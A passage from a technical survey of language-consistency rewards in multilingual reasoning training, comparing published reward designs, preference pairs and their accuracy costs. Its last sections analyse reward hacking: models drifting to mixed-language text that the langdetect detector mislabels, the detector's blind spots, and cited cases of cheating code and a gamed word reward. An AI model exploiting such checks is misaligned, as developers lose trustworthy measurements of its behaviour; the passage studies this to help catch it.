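The other rewards also change the break-even point. If a correct response earns $c$ more than a wrong one in total, both values above must be multiplied by $c$. In *Magistral*, $c$ is 0.9, so the 0.1 bonus is enough if English is less than 11 percentage points more accurate. In the Apple design, a correct and well-formatted answer earns 1.5 before the language reward. The language reward of 0.5 is therefore a third of that, not half, and the break-even bonus in the example group is 0.75.

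Detector errors also reduce the term's effect. If the detector wrongly flags a share $f$ of target-language responses and catches a share $s$ of switched ones, the average bonus is $b(s-f)$ higher for target-language responses than for switched ones. With a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 3%, an additive bonus of 0.25 produces a difference of 0.23, so reaching the break-even difference of 0.25 takes a bonus of about 0.27. For a gated bonus, $s$ and $f$ must be measured on correct responses only.

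The next table shows each published reward applied to the example group. The values are for responses that have the right format and incur no penalty for length or repetition, and they leave out amounts that all eight responses would earn. The values for Raj and colleagues treat the task as all or nothing, and those for Wang and colleagues use the final threshold.

| Reward | Correct, Ukrainian | Wrong, Ukrainian | Correct, English | Wrong, English | Mean, Ukrainian | Mean, English |
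|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| *Magistral* | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| *GRPO Beyond English* | 2.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| Raj and colleagues | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| Fan and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
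| Zhang and colleagues | 1 to 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0.50 to 1.00 | −1.00 |

Three of the designs would still favour English in this group. They may have worked for their developers, who trained other models on other problems, where the accuracy gap may have been smaller. The gap can also close during training as the model gets better at reasoning in the target language, so a bonus that was too small at the start may become large enough.

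The means do not show that a larger term can stop correct answers from ranking above wrong ones. Under the *DeepSeek-R1* reward, a wrong answer with a Ukrainian trace earns the same as a correct one with an English trace, and under the rule of Zhang and colleagues it earns more. In this group, an additive bonus between 0.25 and 1 favours Ukrainian on average but still ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. A gated bonus of any size keeps that ranking and, unlike an additive bonus, never gives language reward to wrong answers.

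### Why a small bonus can still work

In many groups, the rollouts don't differ in correctness, so a small language bonus can determine all the advantages. Suppose all eight rollouts are correct, four in Ukrainian and four in English, and the bonus is 0.1. The rewards are 1.1 and 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.05. After GRPO divides by that standard deviation, each Ukrainian rollout gets an advantage of +1 and each English one gets −1, as if the Ukrainian answers were right and the English ones wrong. The Ukrainian advantages add up to +4, so one such group outweighs about six copies of the example group under an additive bonus, or five under a gated one.

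An additive bonus still favors answers in the intended language when all eight answers are wrong, whereas a gated bonus is then zero for every answer. The two designs therefore have almost the same effect on easy problems, but on very hard ones only the additive bonus still trains the model to use the intended language.

This amplification depends on dividing by the group's standard deviation, which the Apple researchers don't do. Without that division, an all-correct group with a 0.1 bonus contributes only +0.2 towards Ukrainian, while the example group contributes −0.3 under an additive bonus and −0.4 under a gated one. Mistral subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of a larger batch, so its small bonus stays small relative to the differences in correctness. A developer who copies a bonus weight from a paper therefore needs to copy the paper's normalisation too.

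Amplification can also give trivial differences a large effect on training. Raj and colleagues limit this by setting a floor of 0.05 on the divisor. Suppose eight answers follow all their instructions, but four have every word in the right script and four have 90%. Their rewards are 1.30 and 1.27. Without the floor, the better answers would get an advantage of about +1.07 instead of +0.34. The floor affected 44% of all groups in the instruction-following tasks.

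### When no rollout uses the target language

If all eight rollouts are in English, no bonus can favour Ukrainian. Suppose six of the eight answers are correct. Under an additive or gated bonus, the rewards are six ones and two zeros, and the update makes the correct English solutions more likely. Under the rule of Zhang and colleagues, all eight get −1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The all-or-nothing reward of Fan and colleagues also gives no signal in this case, or when the group contains Ukrainian rollouts but none of them is correct.

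The 2.5% minimum in *GRPO Beyond English* addresses this problem, but a gated bonus also requires the rollout to be correct. If all prompts were equally likely to produce a rollout in a language at the minimum, about 12 of the 64 groups in each training step would contain one. If half of those rollouts were correct, only about six groups per step would contain a rollout that receives the bonus.

Zhang and colleagues start with supervised fine-tuning on about 20,000 examples in five languages. Another model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, wrote the responses, and a filter kept those that were correct and in the target language throughout. When selecting problems for each round of GRPO, they count a response as a success only if it is correct, well formatted and in the target language, so the model has solved every training question in that language at least once.

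#### Raising the requirement gradually

Wang and colleagues begin with partial use of the target language. They translate a random 30% of the lines in English traces and fine-tune the model on the mixed result, alongside ordinary English examples. GRPO then pays the 0.1 bonus to any correct response whose step-level consistency (SLC) reaches a threshold $\tau$, which starts at 10%. Every 40 steps, the program measures how many of the correct, well-formatted responses reach $\tau$. If at least 90% do, the threshold rises by ten percentage points, up to a maximum of 95%:

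$$\tau \leftarrow \begin{cases}\min(\tau + 0.1,\; 0.95) & \text{if at least 90\% reach } \tau \\ \tau & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For a trace with ten lines of prose, the first threshold requires one line in the target language and the last requires all ten. Moving from the first threshold to the last takes nine increases, or at least 360 training steps.

The threshold has to rise because a bonus that almost every correct response earns no longer distinguishes among them. Starting at 95% would be too high, since a model that writes 30% of its lines in Korean would almost never earn the bonus. Ideally, some rollouts in a group reach the threshold and others miss it.

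A continuous score also rewards partial progress, and Wang and colleagues tested one that gives a correct response a reward of $1 + 0.1 \times \text{SLC}$. Moving one more line in ten into the target language adds 0.01 to this reward at any point in training. They preferred the rising threshold because they expected a continuous reward to push the model into the target language before it could reason well in it. In their comparison, consistency rose quickly under the continuous reward, but accuracy stayed below the threshold version's throughout.

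#### Starting the trace for the model

Fan and colleagues make correct target-language rollouts more likely by adding the beginning of a solution to the prompt. A teacher model writes a reasoning trace in the language of the question, and the model in training continues from part of it. The share of the trace that it receives at step $t$ is

$$p_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

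until step $T$, and zero afterwards. With a 1,000-token trace, the hint contains all 1,000 tokens at the start, about 854 a quarter of the way to $T$, 500 at the halfway point and 146 at three quarters.

Training has to remove the hints eventually because users will not supply them. In a pilot study with hints of constant length, the model earned more reward during training than a model trained without hints, but it did worse when tested without them. Its responses also became longer and more repetitive.

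Some languages also need hints for longer than others. Fan and colleagues sort languages into high-, medium- and low-resource groups and track the share of questions in each group for which at least one rollout has a positive advantage. They smooth this share by averaging each new value equally with the previous smoothed one, and they stop giving hints to a group once its smoothed share passes a set threshold. A question that the model solves in every rollout also produces no positive advantage, so it is counted the same way as a question that the model never solves. This is probably rare with hard problems.

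### Rejecting the wrong language in preference pairs

DPO and similar methods have no reward that a developer could add a language term to, so the signal has to come from the preference pairs. In *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025) built pairs with a Korean prompt, a chosen response in Korean, and a rejected response entirely or partly in another language.

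They obtained the rejected responses without a detector. For one dataset, they took English instructions and responses that others had translated into Korean, and used the Korean translation as the chosen response and the English original as the rejected one. For another, they inserted random English or Chinese words at random positions in Korean responses. Each dataset has about 10,000 examples. In the translated set, they kept only pairs with length ratios between 0.4 and 2.0.

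Using a translation as the rejected response isolates language well, because the two responses have the same content and language is the most consistent difference between them. Inserting words at random positions is less realistic, since a model is probably more likely to switch languages at a technical term.

Lee and colleagues still used a check to select the chosen responses, keeping only those written entirely in Korean. They acknowledge that such rules cannot distinguish language confusion from legitimate foreign words. A model trained on these pairs could therefore learn to avoid "AI" and "DNA" as well as English sentences, although the paper does not test this.

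Their main method is Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), which Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced in 2024. It combines supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response with a penalty on the rejected one:

$$L = -\log P(y_c\mid x) \;-\; \beta \log \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_c\mid x)}{\text{odds}(y_r\mid x)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y\mid x) = \frac{P(y\mid x)}{1-P(y\mid x)}$$

Here $P$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Lee and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. If $P$ is 0.5 for both the Korean and the English response, the odds ratio is 1 and the second term is 0.1 × 0.693 ≈ 0.069. If training lowers $P$ for the English response to 0.2, the odds ratio rises to 4 and the term falls to about 0.022.

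The first term makes the Korean response more likely, whatever happens to the English one. DPO has no such term, and its margin can grow even when both responses become less likely, if the English one's probability falls faster. This may be one reason why ORPO was better than DPO at keeping the models in Korean in Lee and colleagues' tests, but they did not investigate the cause.

### Building the pairs from detector labels

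Ready-made English responses may not resemble the switches a particular model makes. A developer can instead sample several responses from the model for each prompt, label their language with a detector, and pair a response in the target language with one that switched. This targets the switches the model makes, but it also puts some of the detector's errors into the training data.

When switches are rare, most of those examples would be wrong. At the error rates in the earlier calculation, three quarters of the pairs would train the model against responses that are in the target language, probably ones with a lot of code, formulas or names. Requiring two different detectors to agree would remove many of these pairs. The developer can also reject only responses with a large share of text in the wrong language, but this would miss isolated words.

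Correctness needs attention too. In the example group, each of the four Ukrainian rollouts can be paired with each of the four English ones, which gives 16 pairs with Ukrainian as the chosen side:

| | English response correct | English response wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian response correct | 6 | 2 |
| Ukrainian response wrong | 6 | 2 |

Using all 16 pairs resembles an additive bonus large enough to outweigh correctness, since six of them prefer a wrong Ukrainian answer to a correct English one. Keeping only the eight pairs with a correct Ukrainian response resembles a gated bonus. The developer could also keep the eight pairs in which both answers are correct or both are wrong, which teach the model about language but not about correctness. None of these options works for a prompt with no usable Ukrainian response, and neither does a reward, but with preference pairs the developer can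 translate a correct English response and use the translation as the chosen response.

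## What language-consistency training achieves and what it costs

Language rewards usually keep a model in the target language when the same training without them would have moved it to English. Reported accuracy losses range from almost nothing to about nine percentage points, partly because models and languages differ and partly because the studies measured the loss against different baselines.

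### Compared with a correctness reward alone

The most direct test is to run the same training with and without the language reward. *DeepSeek-R1* reports this test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that also mixed languages during reinforcement fine-tuning. Its language consistency gradually got worse without the reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same in both runs, but coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. The lower coding scores may come from the way the reward counts words, since a Chinese trace about a program needs English keywords and function names. The paper does not test this explanation, and it plots the results for one model without stating the values.

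*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* gives numbers for the Ukrainian run in which Llama-3.2-3B switched to English. Park and colleagues repeated that run with two different language rewards, and once with a filter that discarded rollouts that were mostly in English.

| Training | Accuracy on Ukrainian GSM8K (%) | Ukrainian word ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 82.9 |
| Correctness reward only | 70.9 | 0.3 |
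| Plus 0.5 × share of Ukrainian words | 62.5 | 81.6 |
| Plus 0.5 if at least half the words are Ukrainian | 62.1 | 85.0 |
| Correctness reward, mostly English rollouts discarded | 63.8 | 88.0 |

All three changes kept the Ukrainian share close to its starting level. Accuracy was 7.1 to 8.8 points lower than with the correctness reward alone, but still 8 to 10 points higher than in the untrained model, about half the gain from switching to English. The filter gives no reward for Ukrainian, yet accuracy with it was still 7.1 points lower, so the loss seems to come from reasoning in Ukrainian rather than from a second reward term competing with correctness.

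Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.8, which also involves no language reward, reduced accuracy by 5.3 points. The low-temperature runs had a lower Ukrainian share than the language-reward runs but higher accuracy, although the paper describes them as trailing. The differences between the four remedies are too small to rank them from single runs.

A language reward has less effect when the model would have stayed in its language without it. Qwen-2.5-1.5B mostly kept writing Korean after training on Korean GSM8K. Park and colleagues trained it with and without the reward and tested both versions on Korean general-knowledge questions. The reward raised the Korean word ratio from 71.6% to 75.2% and lowered accuracy from 31.5% to 31.0%. Guessing would score about 25% on these four-option multiple-choice questions, so accuracy could not have fallen much even if the reward had done harm.

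In *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that language-consistency training barely reduced performance in a larger model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on mathematics traces in six languages, then trained it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each response with a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of with a group of rollouts. One run rewarded only correctness, and the other also rewarded use of the target language. The table gives averages for Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian on 70 competition problems, with 16 attempts at each.

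| Stage of Qwen3-4B | Correct (%) | Trace in target language (%) | Never finished (%) | Correct, in target language and finished (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.2 | 39.8 | 4.7 | 28.6 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 61.4 | 99.4 | 21.1 | 60.2 |
| Then correctness reward only | 60.5 | 8.7 | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| Then correctness and language reward | 60.1 | 99.8 | 0.5 | 60.0 |

The language reward lowered accuracy by 0.4 points here, compared with 7 to 9 in the Ukrainian run. Supervised fine-tuning had earlier lowered it by almost 15 points. On English problems, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 74.1% after multilingual fine-tuning and to 74.5% after fine-tuning on English traces alone, so multilingual reasoning was not the cause of the loss. Li and colleagues think the new examples overwrote part of the extensive mathematical training that the released model had already received.

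The reinforcement run with the language reward also used a shorter response limit in its second phase and processed more than twice as many training responses as the run without it, which may have made up for some lost accuracy. The test has only 70 problems, too few to show whether accuracy stayed the same or fell by a few points.

The correctness reward probably moved the model back to English because English responses had a higher average reward early in the run. After supervised fine-tuning, 21.1% of the model's responses in the other languages never finished, mostly because they fell into loops, compared with 3.2% in English. Unfinished responses receive no reward. English's advantage was only temporary, since the run with the language reward almost eliminated unfinished responses while staying in the target languages, and its model ended up as accurate as the one that switched to English.

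### Gradual and immediate language rewards

Wang and colleagues compared three rewards on Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base: correctness alone, correctness plus 0.1 when the whole response is in the target language, and their own reward with a threshold that rises during training. They tested the models on MMATH, which includes competition problems, and the mathematics part of MMLU-ProX, which is easier for these models. The last column below counts only responses that are correct and have at least 90% of their lines in the target language. The accuracies and line shares are averages of the separate results for French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai.

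| Model and test | Reward | Accuracy (%) | Lines in target language (%) | Correct and consistent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, MMATH | Correctness only | 32.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| | Whole response | 26.8 | 93.3 | 20.2 |
| | Rising threshold | 33.0 | 97.5 | 32.3 |
| 8B, MMATH | Correctness only | 40.0 | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| | Whole response | 31.8 | 98.2 | 30.2 |
| | Rising threshold | 38.3 | 97.6 | 37.1 |
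| 4B, MMLU-ProX | Correctness only | 75.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| | Whole response | 69.0 | 91.9 | 48.6 |
| | Rising threshold | 73.9 | 96.9 | 71.0 |
| 8B, MMLU-ProX | Correctness only | 81.2 | 20.7 | 1.5 |
| | Whole response | 77.2 | 98.2 | 74.2 |
| | Rising threshold | 79.0 | 98.5 | 77.1 |

The whole-response reward lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points, and the rising threshold lowered it by at most 2. On MMATH, the 4B model's share of responses that were both correct and consistent was 12.1 points higher with the rising threshold than with the whole-response reward. About half of that advantage came from higher accuracy and half from fewer correct responses falling below the 90% consistency line. For the 8B model, nearly all of the advantage came from accuracy, because the whole-response reward had already made its correct responses consistent.

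However, the models being compared differ in more than their reward. Before reinforcement fine-tuning, the models for the whole-response reward were trained on 50,000 complete traces in the target languages, written by DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, while the models for the rising threshold were trained on English traces with 30% of the lines translated. A better starting point could explain some of the result. But a variant of Wang and colleagues' method with a continuous language reward and no schedule was only slightly more accurate during training than the whole-response reward. If that variant started from the same model as the full method, which the paper implies, the gradual schedule probably accounts for most of the improvement.

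Results on English questions suggest that some of the loss in accuracy has little to do with the difficulty of reasoning in Thai or Korean. On the English version of MMATH, the 8B model scored 46.1% with the correctness reward, 39.8% with the whole-response reward and 45.0% with the rising threshold. Accuracy with the whole-response reward was therefore 6.3 points lower than with the correctness reward in English, compared with 8.2 points lower in the target languages. The whole-response reward may have weakened the model's reasoning in general. The paper gives no language scores for the English questions, so the model may also have answered some of them in another language.

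### Compared with a reward for English

*GRPO Beyond English* examines what a developer loses by rewarding reasoning in the user's language instead of English. The Apple researchers trained nine models from the Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM families, with up to 11 languages and 500 steps per run. When models trained with the reward for the user's language were prompted in the language they had trained on, 94.9% of their reasoning traces were in that language. Reasoning in English was only 1.3 to 4.1 points more accurate, depending on the model.

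These averages leave out the most difficult cases. The 2.5% minimum for native-language rewards excluded languages that a model hardly used before training, and the researchers compared accuracy only where both rewards had successfully set the language. For SmolLM3-3B and most of the post-trained Qwen3 models, the minimum left Chinese as the only non-English language. The small average accuracy loss for those models is therefore weak evidence about languages they handle poorly. The researchers also ran each configuration only once.

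An accidental comparison in the same work supports the view that reasoning in English itself raised the scores. For a few training languages, Qwen3-4B-Base and gemma-3-1b-it kept reasoning in the language of the prompt despite the reward for English. In those cases, their accuracy was close to that of the models with a native-language reward, whereas accuracy improved when the English reward did change the language.

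Some individual results were much worse than the averages. After training on Swahili with the native-language reward, gemma-3-1b-it did worse on easy mathematics than before training, while the reward for English substantially improved its performance. The same happened to gemma-3-4b-it with Bengali. This decline did not occur in the smaller model with Bengali or the larger one with Swahili, so neither model size nor language alone predicts the failure.

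### Why the reported costs differ

The effect on accuracy depends most clearly on the model's starting ability in the target language. In *GRPO Beyond English*, the advantage of reasoning in English was much larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese or German. But the amount of training text in a language is an imperfect guide to the effect. With the rising threshold on MMATH, Wang and colleagues' 8B model was 1.0 point more accurate in French than with the correctness reward alone. It was 5.0 points less accurate in Korean but only 2.3 points less accurate in Thai, which usually has less training text.

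Sustained training in the target language may reduce the loss of accuracy. The Apple researchers contrast their results with work by Qi and colleagues (2025), in which a small amount of training reliably controlled the language of the trace but accuracy still fell, sometimes by more than ten points. Each Apple run used 256,000 rollouts, which gave the model far more practice at solving problems in the target language. The two projects used different models and methods, so the comparison is suggestive but cannot separate the effect of more training from the effects of those differences.

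Forcing the language without any training can lower accuracy far more than training does. As one baseline, Wang and colleagues started the released Qwen3-4B's trace with "Okay" translated into the language of the question. On MMLU-ProX, this raised the average share of lines in the target language from 19.5% to 92.5% and lowered accuracy from 64.9% to 25.9%. On MMATH, accuracy hardly changed (26.2% and 25.7%), perhaps because the limit on response length was already cutting off many of the model's long English traces.

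Prompts that force a model to use a particular language may also increase the losses from a language reward. *GRPO Beyond English* cites work that combined native-language rewards with such prompts and found losses of up to ten points in Chinese and German, two languages with plenty of training data. That work covered only two base models, so the prompts may not be the reason.

Language-consistency training tends to reduce a model's correct answers by a larger share on harder problems. With the whole-response reward, Wang and colleagues' 8B model lost 21% of its correct answers on MMATH but 5% on MMLU-ProX. The 4B model lost 19% and 9%. The Korean experiments by Park and colleagues are consistent with this pattern. After training that included harder problems, the GRPO model that had switched to English was more accurate than the supervised model that had stayed in Korean, by 5.0 points on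 GSM8K and 15.8 points on MATH500. The training methods also differed, so language may not explain the whole gap.

A model can score high on language consistency even when its output is useless. After supervised fine-tuning on traces in the target languages, Wang and colleagues' 4B model wrote 96.1% of its lines in Japanese when answering Japanese MMLU-ProX questions, but its accuracy was 0.6%, apparently because it kept repeating itself.

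### When scores recover but the script does not

The Gnani.AI work shows that a language reward can accompany a decline in the behaviour it is meant to encourage. Raj and colleagues trained a branch called RL-INDIC with a script reward, starting from the same supervised checkpoint as their released model. RL-INDIC scored higher than the released model on XQuAD-Indic exact match (32.0% versus 12.9%) and on following instructions in Hindi (72.3% versus 50.6%). However, on a translated instruction-following test, it produced a smaller share of its output in the requested script (84.6% versus 95.1%).

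One possible explanation is that the reward favored following instructions over using the correct script. On a prompt with four instructions, satisfying one more adds 0.25 to the reward, while writing 80% of the words in the wrong script subtracts only 0.24. A model could therefore get a higher reward by inserting required English terms, or even by writing most of the answer in English, if this helped it satisfy another instruction. Raj and colleagues do not test this explanation, and they conclude only that the added reward did not reliably control the script.

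RL-INDIC also did worse than the released model on several other tests. It scored 13.9 points lower on MMLU-Pro, 13.1 lower on the programming test LiveCodeBench, and 9.0 and 10.4 lower on two mathematics competitions, but 2.0 higher on the broader MATH test. The losses can't be attributed to the language reward, which applied only to answers and allowed the trace to be in English. The branch also used different training tasks and half as many rollouts per prompt, penalized repetition, and scaled advantages differently. Any of these changes could have caused the gains or the losses.

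Even rewarding a model for reasoning in English can make it worse at harder math problems. *GRPO Beyond English* reports that Qwen3-4B, trained with this reward, lost an average of 15.7 points on difficult problems in the language it had trained on. Training on English prompts mostly avoided the decline. A developer who sees a similar drop can check whether the reward caused it by training on the same mixture of tasks without the reward.

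### Correction into the wrong language

Rewarding a model for using one language can also teach it to use that language when nobody wants it. Raj and colleagues found that a model trained only on Indian languages answered English prompts in Indic scripts. If every training prompt is in Hindi, "always write Hindi" and "write in the language of the prompt" earn the same reward, so the training signal can't distinguish between them. Only the second rule leads to an English answer when the prompt is in English, so Raj and colleagues kept some English prompts in the final mixture. RL-INDIC then followed more instructions on an English test than the released model (86.9% against 82.8%), which suggests that it still handled English prompts well. However, the test does not score the script of the answers, so it does not directly check whether the English prompts fixed the problem.

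The same ambiguity affects reasoning traces. In *GRPO Beyond English*, models trained to reason in one language and then prompted in others wrote about half of their traces in the training language, 35.0% in the language of the prompt and 9.0% in English. Models trained on 11 languages consistently followed the language of the prompt, even when it was not one of the 11. A run in a single target language therefore needs test prompts in other languages, and preferably some training prompts too.

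### Results from preference training

Preference training can also move a model towards the target language, but the result depends on the method and the content of the preference pairs. In the Korean experiments by Lee and colleagues, ORPO was better at this than DPO, perhaps because ORPO includes a supervised term.

The judge model at Gnani.AI, trained on preference pairs, offers a less direct test. Raj and colleagues used it to train both the released model and RL-INDIC. They report no comparable share of Indic-script answers on XQuAD-Indic for the released model before this training, so it is unclear whether the judge moved it back towards Indic script. RL-INDIC's F1 score on the same test fell by about two thirds. In one of these runs, the model's ability to follow instructions about an Indian-language passage improved by about five points.

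Both tasks involve Indian languages and a supplied passage, so language alone cannot explain the opposite results. XQuAD-Indic requires a short span copied from the passage, whereas a judge of helpfulness may prefer a fuller answer, though Raj and colleagues did not measure that preference directly. Developers who use preference pairs to correct language should test short factual answers separately, since a model could write in the right language but add unwanted explanation to the answer.

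### Whether mixing languages helps reasoning

Researchers have claimed both that mixing languages helps a model reason and that it harms reasoning, based on different kinds of evidence. If mixing helps, a language reward inherently gives up some of that benefit, but if mixing does harm, the reward could improve accuracy.

The main evidence in favour of language mixing is that QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy fell by 5.6 points when a decoding rule blocked every English word. The rule caused the drop, but it also forced the model to use words to which it assigned lower probability. A useful control would force equally unlikely words without changing the language. If accuracy fell just as much, the drop could not be attributed to the loss of mixing.

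The result also concerns a model that had already learned to mix languages. Blocking English in such a model is different from training it to reason well without English. The results for the rising threshold and the Qwen3-4B run with the language reward both suggest that training can remove most of the loss.

*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) concludes, to the contrary, that language mixing significantly reduces reasoning ability and that rewards should penalise it. Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. They then compared the answer rewards of responses with and without particular words. Responses that contained certain words from other languages generally scored lower.

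This comparison shows only an association, because hard puzzles could cause both the foreign words and the wrong answers. Suppose half of the puzzles are easy. The model solves 90% of these and uses a Chinese word in 5% of its responses. It solves 40% of the hard ones and uses a Chinese word in 20%. Even if the Chinese words have no effect at all, the share of correct answers is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.20 \times 0.4}{0.05 + 0.20} = 50\%$$

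among responses with a Chinese word, and

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.80 \times 0.4}{0.95 + 0.80} \approx 67\%$$

among the rest. A comparison between responses to the same puzzle would remove this particular problem, though not every other one.

Other results in the same paper are also evidence against a causal reading. Responses with "re-evaluate" scored much higher than average and responses with "reevaluate" scored lower, although the hyphen is unlikely to affect the model's reasoning. Xie and colleagues note that "reevaluate" was very rare. They also found that Chinese words became steadily more common in English responses over the first 1,800 training steps, while the model was getting better at the puzzles, so someone who looked only at that trend could conclude that Chinese words help.

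*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, a separate study by Wang and colleagues, is closer to a causal test of which language a model should use. It reports that forcing models to reason in Latin or Han script notably improved accuracy. For a prompt in Hindi or Arabic, this rule switches the whole trace to another script, so the gain is evidence for reasoning in a script the model handles well, not for alternating between languages. The better language may also depend on the problem, which could explain why blocking English hurt QwQ on one set of Chinese problems while restricting it to Chinese helped on another.

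None of these experiments isolates the effect of the switch. A developer could do so by taking traces up to the point where the model changes language, then sampling several continuations in each language and comparing how many reach the right answer. The test should use only traces where the model chooses both languages reasonably often at that point, to avoid forcing unlikely words. Even then, an advantage for English would apply only to the current model, and more training in the target language could change the result.

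## How a model can satisfy the detector without writing in the target language

A detector that was accurate before training can become unreliable once its labels affect the reward. Mixed-language responses lose reward only when the detector flags them, so training makes the ones it misses more common. Measured consistency then rises even if the model is only shifting towards text that the detector mislabels.

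### How training spreads a detector's errors

Suppose a model responds to Thai questions in three ways. Half of its responses are in Thai, 48% are mixtures that the detector flags, and 2% are mixtures that it labels Thai. The Thai responses are correct 40% of the time and the mixtures 60%. A correct response earns 1, a wrong one 0 and a flagged one −1. In a simple model of training, each kind of response grows exponentially at a rate equal to its mean reward. After $t$ units of training, the ratio of mislabelled mixtures to Thai responses is

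$$\frac{0.02}{0.50}\,e^{(0.6-0.4)\,t}$$

This ratio reaches 1 at $t = \ln 25 / 0.2 \approx 16$, when the flagged mixtures are almost gone. The detector now labels every response Thai, although half are mixtures. Its sensitivity has fallen from 96% to almost zero without any change to the detector, so a correction that uses the old sensitivity would also give the wrong switching rate.

The mislabelled mixtures become more common in this example because they are correct more often than the Thai responses. If both were equally accurate, the ratio would stay at 0.04 and about 4% of the remaining responses would be mixtures. The accuracy gap that pushes a model towards English therefore also pushes it towards mixtures that the detector mislabels.

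GRPO can strongly reinforce mixed-language responses that pass the detector when the model rarely succeeds in the target language. If seven of eight rollouts get −1 and the other gets 1 for a correct answer in mixed language that the detector mislabels as the target language, its normalised advantage is √7 ≈ 2.65. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training models to write GPU code, describes the same effect. When a smaller model could not write correct code, programs that cheated were probably the only ones to earn a reward, and normalisation reinforced them disproportionately.

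Models also learn to produce simple surface features when rewarded for them. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes a test with a fake reward for using the word "absolutely". Models that reasoned before answering learned to exploit it sooner than models that didn't, but both ended up close to the maximum reward.

### What langdetect ignores

Several published language rewards rely on langdetect, whose source code shows how mixed text can pass. Before identifying the language, langdetect deletes all Latin letters if there are fewer than half as many of them as non-Latin letters. A line with 60 Thai characters and 29 English letters is therefore treated as entirely Thai. This prevents false alarms on names and formulas, but it also means that almost a third of the letters in a Thai, Korean or Japanese text can be English without affecting the result. Chinese characters count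 as non-Latin, so adding them to a Thai text can increase the amount of English that langdetect ignores.

The program then runs seven rounds of random sampling. In each round, it draws short character sequences and updates the language probabilities until one language exceeds 0.99999 or the round reaches its limit. It averages each language's probability over the seven rounds and reports only languages that score above 0.1, which usually means that they won at least one round. The near-perfect score of the mixed Thai trace means only that Thai won all seven rounds.

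langdetect also reads only the first 10,000 characters by default. At two characters per token, a trace of 12,000 tokens has 24,000 characters, so the model could switch to English for more than half of it without affecting the label.

### The reproduced M-Thinker model

In the mixed Thai trace, the M-Thinker model trained by Wang and colleagues first quotes the whole question in Thai. The rest includes a few Korean words, and in one place the start of a Thai word runs into the English ending "ation". The final answer, 202, is correct.

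Wang and colleagues blame the language check combined with the judge model's reward for matching a correct English solution. The model can satisfy both by reasoning in its stronger languages and including enough Thai to pass the check.

The results fit this explanation. On MMATH, the 4B model trained with the M-Thinker method averaged 35.2% accuracy, compared with 26.8% for the 4B model trained with a small whole-response language reward. But only 86.4% of the M-Thinker model's lines were in the target language, compared with 93.3% for the other model. In about a third of the M-Thinker model's correct responses, fewer than 90% of the lines were in the target language, compared with a quarter for the other model. For the 8B models, these shares were 12% and 5%, respectively.

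The published trace does not prove that training taught the model to exploit the detector. The base model may already have mixed languages in ways that langdetect missed, in which case the reward merely failed to correct it. A developer could test this by having people identify mixed responses from before and after training, then comparing the share that the detector catches in each set. The trace is also a single example, and Wang and colleagues do not report how often such heavily mixed traces pass.

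### M-Thinker's published figures

Zhang and colleagues, who developed M-Thinker, report much higher consistency, but they measured it with the same detector they used in the reward. They also had people read responses to 20 questions in each language and judge whether each response mixed languages. The table compares the results for the five training languages.

| Language | 1.5B model: consistent according to langdetect (%) | 1.5B model: mixed according to people (%) | 7B model: consistent according to langdetect (%) | 7B model: mixed according to people (%) |
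|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 99.8 | 30 | 97.9 | 0 |
| Korean | 98.2 | 45 | 99.4 | 5 |
| French | 99.7 | 15 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Portuguese | 99.8 | 10 | 99.1 | 0 |
| Thai | 99.9 | 55 | 95.7 | 25 |
| Average | 99.5 | 31 | 98.3 | 6 |

Langdetect ranks the two models in the wrong order. It gives the 1.5B model the higher average consistency, but people found about five times as much mixing in that model's responses as in the other's. In Thai, langdetect flagged only 0.12% of the 1.5B model's responses. If the rate of mixing that people found held for all of those responses, langdetect caught at most about one mixed response in 450.

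Zhang and colleagues conclude that the detector is generally robust enough to guide training without significant reward hacking. This is reasonable for the 7B model in most of these languages, but hard to accept for the 1.5B model in Thai or Korean. The samples are small, so 11 mixed responses out of 20 are consistent with a true rate between about 34% and 74%. A reader may also have counted a response as mixed because of one foreign word. People did not check the models' responses before training, so we cannot tell from these figures whether the reward increased the mixing.

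The reproduction differs from the original in several ways besides the measure:

- Zhang and colleagues started from models that had already learned to reason at length, including Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. Wang and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base.
- The original supervised stage used about 20,000 responses, all correct and in the target language. The reproduction's used 550,000 examples, 500,000 of them in English.
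- The original runs allowed sequences of 16,384 tokens, and 24,000 in the second round. Wang and colleagues give a response limit of 4,096 tokens for their GRPO runs.

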